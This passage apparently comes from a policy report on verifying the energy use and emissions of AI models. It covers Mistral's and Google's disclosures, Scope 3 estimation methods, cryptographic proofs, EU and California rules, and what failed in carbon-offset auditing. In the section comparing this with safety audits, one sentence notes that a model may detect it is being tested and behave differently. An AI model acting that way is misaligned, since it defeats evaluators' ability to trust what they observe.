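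Mistral did more than Google to involve outsiders. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the assessment with support from ADEME, the French government's environmental agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. Mistral calls their work a peer review, while Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* calls it an "independent audit". Neither company explains in its announcement what the reviewers looked at, whether they compared any figures with meter readings, or what they concluded. The reviewers may have checked the figures this way, but without a published conclusion readers can't tell how much assurance the review provides.

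Mistral AI acknowledges that the study is a first approximation, partly because chipmakers publish too little about the impact of making AI chips. Later research suggests that this lack of data affects some figures more than others. For ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, researchers including Hubblo took apart an Nvidia A100 chip module. The detailed data changed their carbon estimate by less than 2%, but changed other estimates, especially for metals and minerals, by up to 33%. If the same is true of other chips, Mistral's carbon figure is more reliable than its figure for metal and mineral depletion.

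### Counting AI in a company's carbon accounts

Companies that buy AI services may also want to count the resulting emissions in their own accounts, under purchases from suppliers (part of what accountants call *Scope 3*). They usually don't have a figure from the supplier. In 2026, several groups proposed ways to estimate one.

The simplest way for a company to estimate the emissions from its AI use is to multiply its spending by an industry average for emissions per dollar. Bistline and colleagues, most of whom work for the carbon accounting company Watershed, recommend this only for companies that don't know how many tokens they use. Companies that do know can multiply their tokens by an estimate of energy per token, and then by the local grid's emissions per unit of energy. An energy figure from the provider would be better still, but Bistline and colleagues had to use Google's figure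 for its median prompt as a stand-in.

They illustrate the methods with an invented company in the eastern United States that spends $100,000 a year on 17.6 billion tokens. The last two rows of this table apply Llopis-Garcia's factors to the same tokens:

| Method | Tons a year |
|---|---|
| Spending times an industry average | 13.4 |
| Tokens, Bistline and colleagues, location-based | 5.4 |
| Tokens, Bistline and colleagues, market-based | 3.7 |
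| Google's figures as a stand-in, location-based | 4.5 |
| Google's figures as a stand-in, market-based | 3.2 |
| Tokens, Llopis-Garcia, large model | about 2.0 |
| Tokens, Llopis-Garcia, mid-size model | about 0.5 |

The invented company pays about as much per token as customers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which Llopis-Garcia would class as mid-size. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, so the company could report a 96% cut in emissions just by switching from the first method to the last. An auditor should insist that it recalculate earlier years with the new method before claiming any reduction.

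Part of the gap comes from an error. Llopis-Garcia points out that Bistline and colleagues derived their energy per token from Google's 0.24 Wh, which already includes cooling and other overhead, and then added overhead again. Correcting this lowers the 5.4 tons to about 4.4. Most of the remaining gap comes from different estimates of energy per token and of training.

Llopis-Garcia's central estimate for a mid-size model on an average grid is 0.039 kg per million tokens. To test it, the paper varied the inputs at random 20,000 times, and 90% of the results fell between 18% below and 29% above the estimate. That range leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. If the provider runs the model less efficiently, the estimate rises to 2.8 times the central figure. Counting all the research behind the model, not just the final training run, multiplies the estimate by 1.5 to 2.9. Llopis-Garcia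 acknowledges that nobody has tested the method against metered energy.

The company Greenpixie and the Sustainable AI Group published two other methods in September 2026. Both methods estimate the energy use of closed models from measurements of open ones. According to Llopis-Garcia, the Sustainable AI Group's combined high case is 62% above its central estimate.

All these methods can help a company find its largest sources of emissions or compare two ways of using AI. They can't show whether one provider is cleaner than another if the figure for either provider's energy use is a guess. An auditor can check the customer's token records and arithmetic, but should describe the result as an estimate.

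Outside estimates can also be much higher than a provider's own measurements. One study that Bistline and colleagues cite estimated that a medium-length Gemini prompt uses about 1.6 to 2.2 Wh. That is roughly seven to nine times the median Google measured, though Google's prompts may have been shorter.

### Cryptographic proofs

Providers often refuse to share energy data because it could reveal how much business they do. *Emission Impossible* (Man, Jaffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this using zero-knowledge proofs, a type of cryptography that lets someone prove a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it.

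In their simplified example, a cloud customer's emissions are the grid's emissions per kWh times the data center's total energy use times the customer's share of it. If the data center used 1 million kWh at 400 g per kWh and the customer's share was 0.2%, the customer's emissions would be 800 kg. The provider would send the customer that number and a proof. The proof would let the customer confirm that the provider had used the agreed formula, without revealing the data center's total energy use or the customer's share.

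A correct calculation is no use if the provider made up the inputs. So each electricity meter would attach a digital signature to its readings, and a trusted authority would vouch for the meter's manufacturer. The electricity supplier would sign the grid figure in the same way. Changing a reading would then invalidate its signature. The provider could still bypass the meter, but the supplier bills from the same readings and would want to prevent that.

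The proof can't show whether the provider left out data. If a data center has ten meters and the provider submits readings from nine, the proof will still be valid. Man and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't validate missing data, and suggest tying carbon accounts to financial accounts to make omissions harder. An auditor who knew there were ten electricity bills would notice the missing meter.

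The customer's share is also unproven. A provider could understate every customer's share. One solution would be to prove that the shares add up to 100%, but Man and colleagues leave this for future work. They also leave out emissions from training models and making hardware.

The method's advantage is speed. Outside firms have reviewed the emissions tools that Google and Microsoft offer cloud customers, but according to Man and colleagues, they checked only a sample of the data. Automatic proofs could cover every customer every day. Auditors would still have to visit about once a year to look for missing meters and decide whether the formula was fair.

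### How this compares with a safety audit

The evidence for most of Google's claim is easier to check than the evidence that a model is safe. An electricity meter works the same way during an audit, whereas a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The site's electricity bill also provides an independent total. Safety auditors have no equivalent, because nobody knows everything a model can do.

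The main dispute is over what the number should include. Two competent auditors could agree on every reading, yet one could report 0.03 g and the other 0.09 g for the same prompt, depending on how they treat clean-power contracts. Safety auditors have a similar problem when they decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

For carbon, the auditor can deal with much of this by publishing both results and explaining the difference. That is harder for training, because the result depends on how many tokens the model will eventually serve.

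## Environmental verification rules and their record

Several laws make companies report their energy use or emissions, and some also require an outside check. They apply to AI developers because developers are large companies, sell to consumers or run data centers. Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act requires energy figures for individual models, and developers don't have to publish them.

Most of the rules use the three scopes of carbon accounting. *Scope 1* emissions come from things a company owns or controls, such as a gas turbine next to its data center. *Scope 2* emissions come from generating the electricity, heating or cooling it buys. *Scope 3* emissions come from the rest of the company's supply chain, including suppliers and customers.

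| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Outside check | Figure per model or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU corporate sustainability reporting directive | In force, with a narrower scope from 2027 | Large companies | Compulsory, limited assurance | No |
| California SB 253 | First reports due November 10, 2026 | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | None in 2026, limited assurance planned from 2027, reasonable by 2030 | No |
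| EU directive on consumer green claims | Start date of September 27, 2026 | Anyone making such claims to consumers | Only for labels and promises about the future, no grade set | Only if a company advertises one |
| EU Green Claims Directive | Stalled proposal | Most companies making such claims | Would be compulsory before publication | Only if a company advertises one |
| EU data center reporting | In force | Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | No independent check | No |
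| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of general-purpose models | No routine check | Per model, but confidential |

### The EU's reporting directive

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to publish a sustainability report and have an auditor check it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) cut the number of companies the CSRD covers. For financial years from 2027, a European company will have to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. A developer with 900 employees will be exempt, however much electricity its models use. Member states have until March 19, 2027 to change their laws, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

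*Omnibus explained* (2026), a factsheet from the accountants' trade body Accountancy Europe, sets out a different test for American developers. A parent company outside the EU must report if its EU turnover has exceeded €450 million in each of the last two years and it has an EU subsidiary or branch with turnover above €200 million. A developer with €600 million in EU sales would not have to report under this test if its largest EU subsidiary or branch booked only €150 million of them. The first reports will cover 2028 and come out in 2029.

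The reports describe whole companies, so readers can't find a single model's energy use in them. The original directive provided for extra industry standards, and one for AI or data centers would have been an obvious place to require figures for each model. The revision dropped those standards, although the European Commission may still publish guidance.

The revision also makes it harder for customers to get these figures. For example, a bank may want to include its chatbot supplier's energy use in its own sustainability report. If the supplier has 1,000 employees or fewer, it can now refuse to provide anything beyond the information specified in a voluntary standard for smaller companies. That standard doesn't cover individual AI models.

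Limited assurance remains compulsory. The EU had planned to consider moving to reasonable assurance, but lawmakers removed that step to keep costs down. They also gave the Commission until July 1, 2027 to adopt a common standard for limited assurance. Until it does, auditors in different countries may do quite different amounts of work for the same conclusion.

Companies had complained about the auditors, and the directive mentions a risk that auditors will inadvertently encourage companies to report unnecessary information. More paperwork doesn't necessarily make the figures more accurate, because an auditor could ask for 50 pages on how a company chose which topics to report on and never compare its electricity total with a utility bill.

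### California's SB 253

California's SB 253 is more likely to get emissions figures from the companies that have published least. It applies to public and private companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reports that the law covers about 2,500 companies, including the big AI companies, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report before.

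The first reports, on Scope 1 and 2 emissions, were due on November 10, 2026. The state's detailed rules had taken effect only 29 days earlier, on October 12, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026).

Nobody has to verify these first figures. According to Mayer Brown's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the state accepts good-faith first-year reports based on the best data a company has. Companies would need limited assurance from 2027 and reasonable assurance by 2030, which is stricter than anything the EU now plans. As of August, the state had only proposed a list of acceptable assurance standards from several bodies.

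The day before the deadline, a federal appeals court ruled on a challenge from business groups. It let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand for now, but found that requiring Scope 3 reports, due to start in 2027, probably violates the constitutional right to free speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) warns that the whole law is still at risk. A lower court must decide whether the rest can survive without the Scope 3 provision, and could block all of it if it can't.

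Losing Scope 3 matters more for AI than for most industries because many developers rent their computing. Man and colleagues point out that when a company moves its work to the cloud, the emissions from that work move from its Scope 1 or 2 to its Scope 3. Suppose a developer uses 20 million kWh in its own buildings and 1 billion kWh in rented data centers, all on a grid that emits 350 grams per kWh. It would report 7,000 tons under Scope 2, and the 350,000 tons from rented computing could fall under Scope 3. In that case, a report without Scope 3 would be accurate but omit 98% of the emissions from the developer's electricity.

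How much a developer can leave out of its emissions report depends on its contracts. A company that controls the servers in a leased building may have to count their electricity as its own. The data center's owner may also have to report the emissions, but it would combine them with those of its other customers. Before the ruling, California had proposed starting Scope 3 reporting with five categories, including purchased goods and services, which would normally cover rented computing.

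The court's reasons are useful to anyone drafting a similar law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges thought neither supplier data nor estimates based on industry averages would be accurate enough to justify compulsory Scope 3 reports. That reasoning is reasonable for, say, the emissions of a clothing company's cotton farmers. It applies less well to rented servers, because the data center has electricity meters and often knows which customer used which machines.

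The judges also rejected California's argument that the law was needed to prevent misleading environmental claims, because the state hadn't shown that companies routinely misled people when discussing climate change. The evidence on AI companies isn't clearly stronger. Potasznik's study of their greenwashing relied on one person's judgment, a weakness a court would probably notice.

Two lawyers, Nowak and van Veen, wrote on December 4 in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* (2026) that they had found no information from OpenAI on its global sustainability impacts. That doesn't establish whether OpenAI met California's deadline. The lawyers aren't neutral, because their organizations have filed a complaint about OpenAI with UN human rights experts. The complaint uses an estimate that OpenAI will add 115.78 million tons of carbon dioxide between 2026 and 2030. Nobody can forecast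 a company's emissions to the nearest 10,000 tons, but OpenAI could correct the estimate by publishing its electricity use.

### Green claims to consumers

The EU's Directive 2024/825, whose rules were due to apply from September 27, 2026, covers what companies tell consumers. A developer can't call its chatbot "eco-friendly" without recognized proof of excellent environmental performance, or "carbon neutral" because it bought offsets. A sustainability label must come from a public authority or from a certification scheme in which a third party checks compliance.

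A company that advertises a future goal, such as "net zero by 2030", must also publish a detailed, realistic plan for reaching it. An independent expert must regularly check the company's progress and make the findings available to consumers. The directive doesn't say whether the expert should give limited or reasonable assurance.

A precise claim about the present, such as Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini prompt, needs no outside check in advance, though a regulator could still act if the claim misled consumers. The directive also doesn't protect business customers, so it wouldn't cover a claim that a developer made only to companies buying access to its models.

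The proposed Green Claims Directive would have filled part of this gap. A company would have had to send its evidence to an accredited verifier and get a certificate before advertising a specific environmental benefit. Negotiations stalled in June 2025 when the Commission, after objections to the burden on very small businesses, said it intended to withdraw the proposal. Man and colleagues doubt that auditors could check every emissions claim in a supply chain, because the underlying measurements change so often. That is a good objection to certifying a chatbot's energy use daily, but a developer that advertises a single annual figure could easily have it checked once.

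### Data centers and the AI Act

EU law requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use, waste heat and renewable power to a European database every year. A 100-megawatt AI site is 200 times that size. But operators submit their own figures without independent assurance, and the EU publishes only combined totals, so a town can't look up a nearby data center. The EU also can't tell from a building's total how much electricity one tenant's model used.

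The AI Act comes closest to requiring what an environmental auditor would want. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes each model's "known or estimated" energy consumption, and must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. A developer that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing used. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

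Such an estimate can be very inaccurate. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10,000 chips for 60 days. If it assumed that every chip ran at its maximum power of 700 watts, it would report about 10.1 million kWh. If the chips actually drew 500 watts on average, they used 7.2 million kWh, so the estimate would be 40% too high. It would also leave out cooling and the ordinary processors that support the chips. An auditor would find it hard to call the number false, because the developer only had to estimate.

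The voluntary Code of Practice includes a form for reporting the energy used in training and a standardized measure of the computing needed to run the model. Neither is a figure per prompt. The Act's other environmental provisions are weaker still. Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues (2025) note in *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* that the Act has the AI Office encourage voluntary codes of conduct on reducing environmental impact.

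Even so, the AI Office could learn a lot at little cost. It could ask ten developers for their documentation, choose two of them, and have an engineer compare their energy figures with computing records and electricity bills.

### What went wrong with carbon credits

The longest record of environmental verification by hired auditors comes from carbon credits. Each credit is supposed to represent one ton of carbon dioxide that a project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company can buy credits to offset its emissions. Before a registry issues credits, an auditor approved by the registry checks the project. The project's developer chooses and pays that auditor.

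Giles and Coglianese (2025) wrote in the Science article *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that most offset projects researchers have examined closely greatly exaggerated their benefits, and that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real emissions reductions. All of these projects are supposed to have passed an audit.

For a longer study, the same two researchers looked at 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of the 95. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) describes the result as two-thirds of the auditors who worked on these projects missing the flaws. That can't be the same statistic, because it would mean that a third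 of those auditors had found the flaws.

The researchers chose the 95 projects because earlier work had found that they overstated their benefits, so the 64% doesn't measure how often audits fail in general. An auditor who has approved many projects is also likely to have approved at least one bad one. If 5% of all projects are bad and are spread at random among auditors who have each approved 20, the chance that an auditor has approved at least one bad project is 1 − 0.95²⁰, which is also 64%. The figure is decent evidence that the problem isn't confined to a few rogue firms, but it is consistent with auditors being wrong once in 20 projects or much more often.

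The study also can't show what the audits achieved, because it has no comparison group of similar unaudited projects. The auditors may have stopped even worse projects from getting credits, but that would help buyers little if most of the credits that passed are worthless.

Giles and Coglianese blame the auditors' incentives and an unconscious bias toward the client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). The climate news outlet Drilled quotes their study's point that sellers, buyers and registries all gain when a project claims more credits. A company that buys offsets can advertise the same reduction whether or not the credits are real, so it has less reason than most buyers to check that it got what it paid for. The offset industry responded to the article, and reddmonitor published the researchers' reply in *Caveat emptor*.

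The conclusion that auditing can't make offsets reliable is probably right, but incentives are only part of the reason. Suppose a forest project predicts that loggers would have cleared 1,000 hectares without it. They clear 100, so the project claims credit for saving 900. If they would have cleared only 200 without the project, it saved 100 hectares, and eight-ninths of its credits represent no saved forest. An auditor can measure the 100 cleared hectares from satellite images, but nobody can measure how much loggers would have cleared without the project, because that didn't happen.

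In the Gujarat experiment, changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked cut false reports by about 80%. Those auditors were measuring pollution from chimneys or pipes. The same reforms would probably make offset auditors more honest about cleared forest, but the auditors would still have to guess whether the 1,000 hectares would have been cleared without the offset project.

For AI, this record gives strong reason to doubt claims that a product avoids emissions elsewhere, such as Google's claim of 6 million tons from a mapping tool for solar installers, but less reason to doubt figures for electricity use, which can be checked with a meter. One of the bad incentives also applies to AI, because a company that counts its AI suppliers' emissions in its own carbon accounts looks better when the suppliers' figures are low, and so may not complain if they are too low. A local utility or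 a town worried about its power supply would be a more useful critic.

### Does assurance make emissions figures more accurate?

Comparing companies whose emissions figures have been assured with companies whose figures haven't is a poor way to measure how much assurance improves accuracy. Assurance has often been voluntary, and companies with good meters and careful staff are more likely to buy it. Suppose the assured figures are off by 4% on average and the others by 12%. If the assured figures would have been off by 5% without assurance, the auditors account for one of the 8 percentage points between the groups. The other seven come from existing differences between the companies.

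The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because an auditor who finds an old mistake may make the company publish a correction. Assured companies can then seem to make more errors when they are only finding more of them.

The California judges credited studies in which compulsory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Those results support making developers publish their figures, but they don't show that auditing the figures would cut emissions further. A study that measures emissions using companies' own reports also needs some independent check that emissions actually fell.

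California's timetable could provide better evidence, because the same companies will report without compulsory assurance in 2026 and, if the plan goes ahead, with it in 2027. Researchers could check a sample of figures from both years against utility bills. If, for example, the average error fell from 12% to 7% at companies new to assurance, and from 5% to 4% at companies that already had it, the second group's improvement would give a rough idea of how much companies improve with practice. Assurance might then account for about four of the first group's five points of improvement. That estimate would be too high if companies with worse figures improve faster anyway, but the method would still be much better than comparing two different kinds of company in the same year.

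### Whether customers are asking

Verifying environmental figures does little good if nobody uses them. Sampatsing and colleagues interviewed 11 people at 10 organizations in the Netherlands that use AI. Nine said that business efficiency was the priority when they adopted it, with little thought for the environment. One monitored AI's environmental effects, and four others tracked how many tokens they used. Six had done nothing to reduce the impact. The rest mentioned occasional steps such as using smaller models or writing better prompts.

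Eleven people are too few to represent a whole industry. Even if the researchers had chosen them at random, one in 11 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. Instead, they recruited through their own contacts and those of Accenture, a consulting firm that employs one of the researchers. They had hoped for about 15 interviews but struggled to find people who knew enough about both AI adoption and sustainability. Looking for such people may have biased the sample toward companies that pay more attention to sustainability than most, which makes the result more discouraging.

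The researchers suggest that current regulations aren't very effective. Six participants said the CSRD had prompted sustainability reporting, mainly at larger companies, while only one reported any influence from the AI Act. But the interviews took place between April and June 2024, before the AI Act came into force and before the first CSRD reports were due, so they can't show whether either law works. They do show that a customer might have nothing to compare with a supplier's figure, although the four participants who tracked tokens could make a rough estimate.

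### What to write into an environmental audit of AI

A legislature or a large customer could avoid several of these problems with a short requirement:

> Each year, the developer shall publish the total electricity used to train its models and the total used to run them, in the data centers it owns or rents. An auditor that the developer does not choose shall give reasonable assurance on both totals. The developer shall report offsets and avoided emissions separately and not subtract them.

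Including rented data centers would close the largest gap in SB 253, but only if the law also required the owners of those data centers to give developers and auditors their meter readings.

Reasonable assurance would cost more than the limited assurance the EU has settled for, but electricity use is easy to check against meters and bills. The auditor should give no assurance on avoided emissions if the developer can't support its account of what would have happened otherwise.

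The requirement uses company totals because they are easier to defend against claims of trade secrecy. A regulator that needs figures for each model could collect them confidentially, as the AI Office already can, and have the auditor check that they add up to the published totals. A developer that advertises a figure per prompt should have to get it checked too.

American drafters also face the risk that a court will treat rented computing as part of Scope 3 and block the requirement on the same grounds as California's. Asking for the metered electricity used by a developer's own computing jobs should be easier to defend than asking for an estimate of its suppliers' emissions, though no court has ruled on that distinction. Collecting evidence first would also help, for example by measuring a few developers' electricity use and comparing it with their public statements.
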